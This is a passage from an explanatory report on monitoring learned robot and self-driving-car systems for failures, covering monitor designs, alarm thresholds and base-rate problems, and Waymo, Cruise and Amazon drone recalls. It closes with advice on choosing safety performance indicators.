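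unfamiliarity = ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖

The double bars mean the distance between the two outputs, which is small for scenes like those in the training runs and usually larger for new ones. Both networks receive the image after the robot's vision software has processed it, so a change that the software filters out, such as a different wall colour, barely affects the score. But if the software filters out something important, the monitor will miss it too.

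An unfamiliar scene may also be harmless, and a robot can fail in a familiar one. Sinha and colleagues describe an attacker who edits a warning sign out of a robot's camera images. The edited images could look like those of any other corridor, which would keep the score low.

Another signal is disagreement between models. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with two networks that detect objects, one from camera images and the other from lidar. Their monitor compares the class, distance and size of the objects each network detects and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. It checks only a zone around the car that grows with speed and bends with the steering, because distant mismatches are common and rarely matter.

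This signal misses any error that both networks make. If each overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 and the errors are independent, both overlook one in a million. If half of the errors happen in conditions that make both networks fail, such as heavy rain, both overlook one in 2,000. With only two networks, an alarm also doesn't show which one is wrong.

A monitor can also predict the next moment from the last few and measure the error. If the delivery robot's wheels should carry it 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second and it moves only 5, it is probably slipping. But this monitor can miss failures that unfold predictably. If a car's software mistakes a person lying in the road for a shadow, the car drives on at a steady speed and every image may match the prediction until the impact. The monitor can also raise false alarms, because a lively crowd produces large errors even when there is no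 danger.

Other monitors check the robot's plans. Many robots plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford thesis, measures how much the plans change in the overlap. The robot's network can produce many different plans for the same scene, so the monitor samples a batch each time and compares the two batches:

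inconsistency = Σ *D*(earlier plans for the overlap, new plans for the overlap)

*D* is a statistical distance between the batches, and the sum runs from the start of the task. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right gets a high score, while one that heads steadily for the wrong place gets a low one. In simulations where robots mostly stalled or drifted off, this signal alone caught 44% of failures.

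Römer and colleagues instead measure how scattered the plans are at a single moment. For each planned step, their monitor divides space into small cells and finds the share *p* of sampled plans that fall in each:

entropy = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

If ten sampled plans all fall in one cell, the entropy is 0 bits. If five go left and five go right, it is 1 bit, and if all ten fall in different cells, it is 3.3 bits. Having two clear options therefore raises the entropy much less than having no clear plan. Entropy is also low when the model is confident but wrong, because the sampled plans mostly agree.

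Agia uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to detect when a robot consistently makes no progress. The monitor prompts the model with the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit to determine whether the robot is failing. The method suits stalls, which are easy to see and rarely urgent, but it is slow and can miss subtle errors. In a simulated box-closing task, it caught 77% of failures.

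The simplest signal is a breach of a fixed safety margin. For a car at speed *v* with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the margin ahead could be:

margin = *vt* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) needs about 26 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared. The rule needs no training data, but it works only for objects the car has detected. It also misses hazards unrelated to distance. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a robot leaves a blanket on a space heater, and the harm may follow long after the robot has moved away.

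### Setting the alarm threshold

Every score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to set one using only successful runs, which is convenient because nobody wants to crash a robot many times to collect failures. In its simplest form, the developer records the highest score in each of *M* successful runs, sorts these peaks from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position *k* as the threshold:

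*k* = (*M* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

Here δ is the share of successful runs allowed to raise a false alarm. For 50 runs and δ = 5%, *k* is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest peak. If the next successful run is under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or about 4%.

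The guarantee holds on average over the sets of 50 runs the developer might have collected. About one set in 20 would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9%. The number of runs also limits how low δ can be. With ten runs, δ cannot be below 1/11, or about 9%, and a bound of one false alarm in 10,000 successful runs requires collecting 9,999 successful runs.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Römer and colleagues point out, as does Agia, that a guarantee of catching failures would require data on failures.

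The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. Suppose the peaks in successful runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13.3 then gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs. If a dirty lens raises every peak by 2, the rate rises to 26%, although the robot may be working as well as before. A change that lowers the scores would reduce false alarms but could hide real failures.

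Something like this may have happened in the experiments by Römer and colleagues. They averaged their results over values of δ from 1% to 10%, so the average bound was 5.5%. The two kinds of threshold that their proof covers gave false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs. The tests included changed objects and starting positions, which the bound doesn't cover. They also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity network and to set its threshold, although they note that the proof requires separate runs. A network gives unusually low unfamiliarity scores to the runs it was trained on, which makes the threshold too low.

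### Results on robots

Agia's thesis includes Sentinel, a monitor that he and his colleagues first published in 2024. It combines the check for inconsistent plans with the vision-language model and raises an alarm if either one does. They tested it on a real robot that had to push a chair into place. They set the threshold using ten successful runs, then tested the monitor on 20 others, half of them failures.

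Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when unfamiliarity and entropy are both high. They tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two tasks with real robots (folding a rope and pushing a chair). They set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The table shows averages over the five tasks for two types of threshold.

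| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent plans only, chair | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model only, chair | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel, chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| FIPER, more sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time allowed |
| FIPER, conformal threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time allowed |

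Sentinel's perfect score comes from only ten failures, so its true detection rate could be well below 100%. The times for the vision-language model also seem to leave out the wait for an answer, since the cloud service took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia says Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

FIPER's more sensitive threshold has no conformal guarantee, and its results varied widely between tasks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 0.96 for pushing the chair but only 0.66 for sorting blocks. Guessing would score 0.50 on either task. When Römer and colleagues let either signal raise the alarm, the monitor with the more sensitive threshold caught practically every failure but raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs.

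Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a monitor that reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model, using failures as well as successes. This is difficult because the developer usually knows that a run failed but not when it went wrong. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it, labelling the whole run as a failure trains the monitor to treat the good grasp as a mistake.

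Park and colleagues instead compare only the highest score in a failed run with the highest in a successful one. Training reduces this penalty:

penalty = max(0, *m* − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

Scores run from 0 to 1, and *m* is the gap the training aims for. If *m* is 1 and the peaks are 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.7. A second penalty encourages scores to stay high after their sharpest rise. In simulation, balanced accuracy was about 19 percentage points higher with this training than with labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure.

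They also collected 320 runs of a real robot arm on eight tasks with cubes and kitchen objects, of which 120 failed. On tasks left out of training, balanced accuracy was 0.91 for cubes and 0.97 for kitchen objects. A score of 0.97 could mean the monitor caught every failure and raised a false alarm in 6% of successful runs. In simulation, monitors that relied on unfamiliarity often did much worse on new tasks, and one fell from 0.67 to 0.51, little better than guessing.

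These results are encouraging for new tasks, but the thresholds allowed false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs. Park and colleagues set the thresholds for new tasks using successful runs from the old tasks, so the conformal guarantee holds only approximately, as they acknowledge. The method also needs recorded failures, which are easy to collect for a robot dropping a carrot but not for a car hitting a pedestrian.

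### A car that stops for the unexpected

Aslam and colleagues tested their monitors separately in a car park. In one test, they stuck a picture of a car on a box and put the box in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network didn't recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone around the test car, the disagreement triggered an emergency stop.

In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. A second monitor, which looked for unfamiliar objects in the camera image, flagged the person and stopped the car. The alarm also started a recording, which the researchers used to retrain the detection software. On the next attempt, the software recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm, so stopping for that person now depended entirely on the ordinary driving software.

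The two tests show that the monitors can work on a real car, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also did not include the planned backup, which would group lidar points by simple geometric rules and let the car continue at reduced capability. Without it, the car's only response to an alarm was an emergency stop.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a robotaxi fails dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000. Its monitor catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of other trips, which is better than any monitor in the table managed on both counts. In a million trips there are 100 failures, and the monitor catches 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms:

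share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. The same monitor would look excellent in a laboratory. Park and colleagues' real-robot runs ended in failure 37.5% of the time, and at that failure rate 98% of the monitor's alarms would be real.

A fleet that makes 60,000 trips a day would have about six dangerous failures and 600 false alarms. With FIPER's more sensitive threshold, it would have about 21,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 3,800 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the 95% monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one trip in 10,500. Checking that rate takes many thousands of successful trips, which a large fleet can supply but a laboratory probably can't.

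Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms if they make different mistakes. If both have the same rates as before and err independently, together they catch 90% of failures and raise a false alarm on 0.01% of trips, so almost half of their joint alarms are real. But rain or low sun may confuse both. If the second monitor also raises an alarm on 30% of the trips where the first gives a false alarm, only about 3% of their joint alarms are real.

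The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. An unnecessary emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision, while slowing from 13.4 to 10 metres per second adds a few seconds to the trip and reduces the braking distance from 22 metres to 12.5. A car could therefore slow down at a low threshold and stop only at a higher one. Choosing how many alarms across a fleet should trigger an investigation is a separate decision.

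### Enough time to act

A car braking from 13.4 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared takes about 3.4 seconds (13.4/4) to stop and travels 22.4 metres. If the monitor warns that the driving computer is about to fail, the computer has to keep working for those 3.4 seconds unless a backup system can stop the car.

A warning about a stationary obstacle can come slightly later. The car needs 22.4 metres to stop and would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds at its original speed, so a warning just over 1.7 seconds before the expected impact is enough if braking starts at once. If the warning comes only one second before, the car still hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h.

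Computing the alarm takes part of this time. The car would travel 188 metres during the 14 seconds it took Agia's vision-language model to answer. Park and colleagues tried a smaller model that took 2.3 seconds per check, during which the car would travel 31 metres. Their own monitor took a thousandth of a second, in which the car would travel just over a centimetre.

Many monitors also add up scores over several moments so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues found that this greatly reduces false alarms and delays detection only slightly. But even a slight delay leaves a car less distance to brake.

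The detection times in robot studies are measured from the start of the task, so they don't show how long before a failure the monitor gives warning. Park and colleagues came closer to measuring this warning time in simulation, where their alarms came on average 2% to 8% of the run's length before the failure began, or about one to five seconds in a one-minute run. However, these figures depend on another AI model's judgment of when each failure began. Four researchers agreed with 91% of its judgments, but they were allowed to accept small timing errors, which may be as large as the warning time.

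Other machines need different lead times. A drone 30 metres up that descends at 2 metres per second needs 15 seconds to land, while a slow robot arm may need only a fraction of a second to stop.

### What the fleet records

An alarm can also determine which data the car keeps. The sensors in Aslam and colleagues' project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, too much to store or upload in full. A car can continuously overwrite a short recording in memory and save it only after an alarm, so the file includes the seconds before and after the alarm.

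A 30-second clip from such sensors is about 13 gigabytes, which would take about an hour and a half to upload over a mobile connection of 20 megabits per second. If the fleet uploaded a clip for each of its 600 daily alarms, it would send about eight terabytes a day, nearly all of it from false alarms. Instead, the car could first send a one-megabyte summary in less than half a second, with the time, place, software version, scores and detected objects. The operator could then choose which clips to collect over a faster connection at the depot.

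The saved clips don't include failures that trigger no alarm. In the fleet with six dangerous failures a day, the monitor would miss about 0.3 a day, or 110 a year.

Retraining on those clips can make the remaining failures harder to find. Suppose it eliminates 90% of the failures that the monitor catches and none of those it misses. The fleet would then have about 0.57 detectable failures and 0.3 silent ones a day, so the silent share would rise from 5% to about a third.

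Operators can look for silent failures by saving clips at random, but if each car saved 1% of its driving this way, the fleet would record only about one of the 110 silent failures a year. Recordings triggered by hard braking, an impact sensor or a passenger's complaint would catch more, because these triggers don't depend on the AI detecting its own mistake. But these recordings would rarely capture a near miss with an undetected pedestrian.

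## Accident records and recalls of deployed fleets

A failure that triggers no alarm on the car can still leave a record elsewhere, such as a crash report, a traffic citation or a video from someone else's camera. For a large fleet, the simplest way to use these records is to count the crashes and divide by the miles driven.

### Waymo's crash rate

In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. Its fleet had passed 100 million miles that July. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. The two analyses may not be independent, because Ars Technica has republished articles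 from the newsletter. By November 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Serious crashes are rare, so percentages like these can depend on a handful of events. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over the same miles and the robotaxis had three, a reduction of 90%. A true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes could plausibly produce a count of three, so the real reduction could be between 71% and 98%. Even 71% would be a large advantage. A rise in the reduction from 91% to 95% cuts the remaining crash rate by 44% on paper, but with counts this small it could easily be chance.

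The human benchmark also has to cover the same kinds of road as the fleet. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so adding freeway trips lowers a fleet's crash rate even if it drives no better. Waymo began freeway service in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year. If the rate in that city fell too, the cars' mileage there must have more than tripled. The rate is the right figure for comparing Waymo with human drivers, but the count matters more to a city that has to deal with the crashes.

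A crash rate doesn't show whether a crash was avoidable. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo said the car hit her at under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its model. The lower speed would cut the energy of the impact by more than four-fifths. But the comparison starts with the car already travelling at 17 mph past a school at drop-off time, and federal investigators are examining whether it should have been going more slowly.

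More importantly, the injury-crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures no one. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 over the failures described below, and the available records of those failures list no injuries. An American manufacturer has to file a recall when it finds a safety defect. Waymo, which owns its cars, remedies the defect by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

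### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports. NHTSA wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, because the fleet was driving two million miles a week. Waymo said the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign from its angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

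The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own recordings. All 519 of its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's assistant police chief said that the bus drivers had reported nothing. The cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo cars by 29 October, when the district first wrote to the company, and 19 by 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

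In its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports that its own field monitoring found the first known event, which occurred on 22 September. This may be the Atlanta case, although Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and the regulator describes one that stopped. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A long-standing feature moves the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

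Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous alone, so testing each separately could have missed the problem. Waymo installed a correction on every car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

#### What the fix did not cover

Some violations don't fit this explanation. Atlanta's schools had recorded cases since May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had 19 violations, so Waymo's count leaves out at least seven of them. There was probably more than one cause, and the November update dealt mainly with one of them.

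The Austin school district concluded almost at once that the update had failed, but its evidence was weak. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the district's lawyers cited five violations after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that new software was in place. One car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road. All 19 recorded violations, including these five, took place by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the update did not reach the last cars until the 17th. The lawyers asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets for about four hours each morning and afternoon, and Waymo declined.

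Later violations are better evidence. In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transport director said that "another two or three violations" followed (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the total had reached 24 violations.

There were five violations in the two months after the update, which included about six weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, nine would be expected in six weeks, but chance alone would give five or fewer about 12% of the time. So the cameras had shown that the problem persisted, but not whether the update had reduced it.

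The violation on 12 January had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Better planning software would not have corrected that answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

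Waymo told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles. Checking the claim requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the count for its own cars and how the company had first learned of each incident.

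#### The federal query

In November 2026 the regulator opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator acted because most of the incidents came after the fix was supposedly complete. By the end of January, Austin and Atlanta had together reported 33 violations, 25 of them from before the update was complete. If the regulator counted all 25, it must know of more than 25 later ones, although those districts had reported only eight.

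Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the later period was longer and the fleet had grown, so this doesn't show that the weekly rate stayed the same. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. There were roughly 20 weeks of school between then and the query, and at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations. That is good evidence of a real improvement, provided that the cameras kept working and Waymo didn't simply keep its cars away from the buses. However, a citation is only issued if somebody catches the violation, and the first event on Waymo's own list didn't lead to one. The November 2025 update was probably not enough, and later changes probably produced most of the improvement.

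No collision was reported in any of the 33 violations. By the 3/*n* rule, this rules out only a collision risk above about 9% per violation. If the true risk were 1%, about seven in ten sets of 33 violations would still include no collision.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past closure signs on a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee met the next day, restricted freeway driving and introduced measures to give the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

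Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Advance information about planned closures could help with the signs in Phoenix, but it would not stop a car from steering between cones to avoid something else. A passenger in another incident in May told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed the construction signs (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo suspended freeway trips again and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car down near them. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

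These 13 incidents happened on only three days. Cars running the same software reached the same closure and made the same mistake. Counting them as 13 independent failures would therefore make the evidence look far more precise than it is.

The second remedy failed as well. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of the next federal filing, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a road closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

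California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because people work in freeway closures. The department said in a statement that the Burlingame incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, for which it has no final remedy yet.

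Waymo said the incidents came from unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps" in improving its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

The AutoSpies list starts on 1 October, 14 weeks after the cars returned to freeways. In spring there had been three bad days in about five weeks, a rate that would give roughly eight in 14 weeks. If there really were no bad days in that period, anyone reviewing the remedy in September would have had good statistical grounds for believing that it worked, assuming conditions had stayed the same. But the cars may have driven fewer freeway miles at first, met fewer closures in summer or received new software in the autumn. Counting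 how many closures the cars met, and how many they handled correctly, would help show whether the remedy worked or the cars had simply met few closures.

### Floodwater and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes, and four days later decided to recall 3,791 of them. The restrictions were an interim remedy that kept cars away from likely floods but did not change how they behaved at one. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

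The first car had detected the danger, which is the hard part for an on-board monitor. What failed was the response.

The police case took much longer. On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but after passing traffic hid the officer, it moved off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo began updating its software in mid-September, finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

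Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of an entry in the federal crash database, almost certainly contains Waymo's original report of this crash. Waymo wrote that officers were directing traffic, that its car stopped and that it "proceeded into the intersection" after the cross traffic cleared. It did not mention that an officer had told the car to stop or that the car had lost sight of him. Someone searching the database would find an 8 mph collision in cloudy weather, with no injuries, and could not identify the fault.

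### The Cruise crash

Koopman and Widen use the example of a robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and followed its programmed response, which was to leave the traffic lane, dragging the woman about six metres.

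As in the case of the hidden officer, the software stopped accounting for a person once it could no longer detect them. Testers could look for this fault by hiding a person from the sensors at different moments in many situations.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first public account. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, while Cruise said it had shown the department the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without the new software, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so a clean record up to 1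 October would have been very weak evidence that the cars were safe from this failure. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, so there is no fleet record from which to judge whether its remedy worked.

### Two drones in the rain

Delivery drones have had a similar problem with shared software. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon. Federal investigators' records show that rain had disturbed the lidar sensors that measure height. When the drones were about 60 metres up, the software wrongly registered a landing and cut the motors. A recent update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, and the MK30 lacked the contact switches that an earlier model used to confirm a landing.

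This closely resembles the probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss. The drones crashed at a test site, where they could do little damage, and nobody was hurt. Amazon paused its customer deliveries for about two months and changed the software. The company disputed the suggestion that the old switches would have prevented the crashes, and nobody can repeat the two flights to check.

### Which records gave warning

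The dates for Waymo's four types of failure show how long the cars kept driving with a known problem and what later raised doubts about the remedy.

| Failure | From first known event to remedy on all cars | Sign that the remedy was inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 56 days by Waymo's dating, about six months by Atlanta's | New violations on bus cameras |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 79 days | Cars in closed lanes again in October |
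| Driving into floodwater | Same day, as a restriction | Cars in flooded streets the next month |
| Ignoring a hidden officer | 182 days | None so far |

In each of the first three rows, the warning signal was a breach of a specific rule, and it appeared before anyone was hurt. Ordinary near-miss measures would have missed many of these breaches because they rely on a short time-to-collision. There is none when a car passes a stopped bus with no child in its path, or when it drives in an empty closed lane. The overall crash rate would not have revealed the breaches either, since they barely affected it.

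Evidence from outside the company mattered most in the school bus case. Waymo's monitoring found an event and its engineers traced a cause, but the school district's cameras showed how often the violations happened and that they continued after the update. The cameras worked independently of the car's software and recorded the same buses before and after the update, so the counts were roughly comparable. In the closed-lane and flood cases, Waymo reacted within days of the first events it lists but struggled to find a lasting remedy.

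Earlier warnings are easy to find once the outcome is known. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that six Waymo cars got stuck on a closed road beside a freeway ramp in San Francisco in April 2024. In hindsight, this could be called the first sign of the roadworks problem, although the first car had pulled over behind the cones to get out of the traffic, and human drivers followed it in as well. Waymo's driverless cars weren't yet using Bay Area freeways, and a large fleet has many odd incidents that never lead to anything. To judge whether this one was a useful warning, an analyst would need the full list of incidents from 2024 and would have to pick out the important ones without knowing what happened in 2026.

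The cases are also a biased sample. The school-bus violations became visible because Austin had put a camera on every bus. No comparable network films robotaxis passing too close to cyclists, so that kind of fault could last much longer without anyone recording it. Remedies that work rarely make the news, which makes failed ones look more typical than they are. Waymo dominates the list partly because it has by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States. A smaller company with no recalls may have safer cars, or it may have driven too few miles for anyone to notice a fault.

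## Choosing warning signals and setting their thresholds

The cameras on Austin's school buses turned out to be a good check on Waymo's software update, although nobody had installed them for that purpose. A developer can't rely on such a check existing by chance, so before release it has to decide what to count, what limit to set, and what to do if the count exceeds that limit.

### Where to find a signal

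The delivery robot's safety case, its hazard analysis and its test results can each suggest something to count.

#### A claim in the safety case

Koopman (2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measurement with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. Suppose the robot's safety case claims that no more than 1 crossing in 10,000 takes longer than six seconds. The robot can time every crossing, so the indicator is the share that take more than six seconds, and the threshold is 1 in 10,000. If the share stays above that threshold, the claim is false and the argument that relies on it fails, even if every slow crossing happened on an empty road. On-time grocery delivery is also worth measuring, but it isn't a safety performance indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

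Some claims cannot be measured directly. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car at a pedestrian crossing. The safety engineers want to know how often the car fails to detect a pedestrian, but the car cannot count the people it misses. The specialists who built the detector may therefore suggest a proxy, such as the detector's uncertainty, which they can estimate by comparing the answers of several networks. Darkness, bad weather and speed are other possible proxies because they affect how well the detector works. A proxy can also fail, for example when all the networks miss the same person, so the developer should test it on recordings in which people have marked every pedestrian by hand.

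UL 4600 leaves much of this to the developer. It gives criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't dictate what the case looks like, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, who helped write the standard. An independent assessor has to check the case for completeness, but the assessor may work for the same company, which doesn't have to show the case to outsiders. The public may therefore never learn which indicators a company uses or whether it has breached one.

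#### An assumption in the hazard analysis

Leveson, who developed STPA, proposed in 2015 that developers look for leading indicators among the assumptions behind a design. An assumption that is true at release can become false later because the surroundings change or people start to use the machine differently. The hazard analysis of the delivery robot found four assumptions that could lead to a severe accident if they became false, and the company can measure something about each.

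| Assumption | What to measure | Why it might become false |
|---|---|---|
| An approval is still valid when it arrives | Time from the operator's decision to the robot's start | The mobile network gets busier |
| The crossing takes as long as planned | Speed during the crossing | The motors wear out |
| The robot's model of the road is up to date | Age of the camera image behind each decision | An update needs more computing time |
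| Stopping is always safe | Number and length of stops in the road | The company expands to busier streets |

These signals can come very early. Approvals may get slower for weeks before a late one sends a robot out in front of a car. Some assumptions are about the company itself, and the robot's data doesn't directly show when they fail. If the analysis was based on each operator looking after five robots, and a manager raises the number to 12, the company can know the assumption has failed before the first late approval.

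Leveson also wants developers to plan how to handle each assumption. They can try to keep it true, for example by limiting the number of robots per operator, and limit the harm if it fails, for example by making approvals expire. Schubert and colleagues cite similar work by Gautham and others, who used STPA to design monitors for a system's data, network and functions.

#### A failure found in testing

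In the simulated crossing, a one-second delay in the approval and a speed of 1.2 metres a second caused a collision only when they occurred together. The company should therefore count the crossings that have both a late approval and a slow speed, whether or not a car is near. Separate totals for late approvals and slow crossings could stay the same even if the two problems began to coincide on hot afternoons.

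Crossings as bad as the simulated one may be too rare to count, so the company could relax the definition to a delay of half a second and a speed below 1.35 metres a second. At those thresholds, the simulated car is 16 metres away when the robot reaches the far kerb, about half the usual margin of 31 metres. The looser definition would therefore still count dangerous crossings.

People who know a component well can identify failures that no test has produced. Schubert and colleagues recommend both consulting these experts and working down from the safety requirements, because systematic methods often depend on unstated assumptions that an expert may notice.

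For the delivery robot, the safety case, the hazard analysis and the simulator all point to late approvals and slow crossings as warning signals. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the testers simulated what the analysts had already thought of. None of them would have led the company to count how often the robot mistakes a wet road for pavement, because nobody suspected that fault. The company also needs a signal that doesn't depend on its own expectations, such as complaints from the public.

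### Choosing among the candidates

A robot can log hundreds of measurements, and the company cannot investigate every change. The most important requirement for a warning signal is that it shares a cause with the severe accident, which rules out using bumps against kerbs to warn of late approvals.

A warning signal must appear early enough for the company to act. An on-board monitor may need to warn only seconds ahead, while a company may need days to find and correct a fault. If the signal is too rare, the company will wait months for enough events to reveal a change. The robot should be able to measure the signal reliably, and the measurement should mean the same thing before and after a software update.

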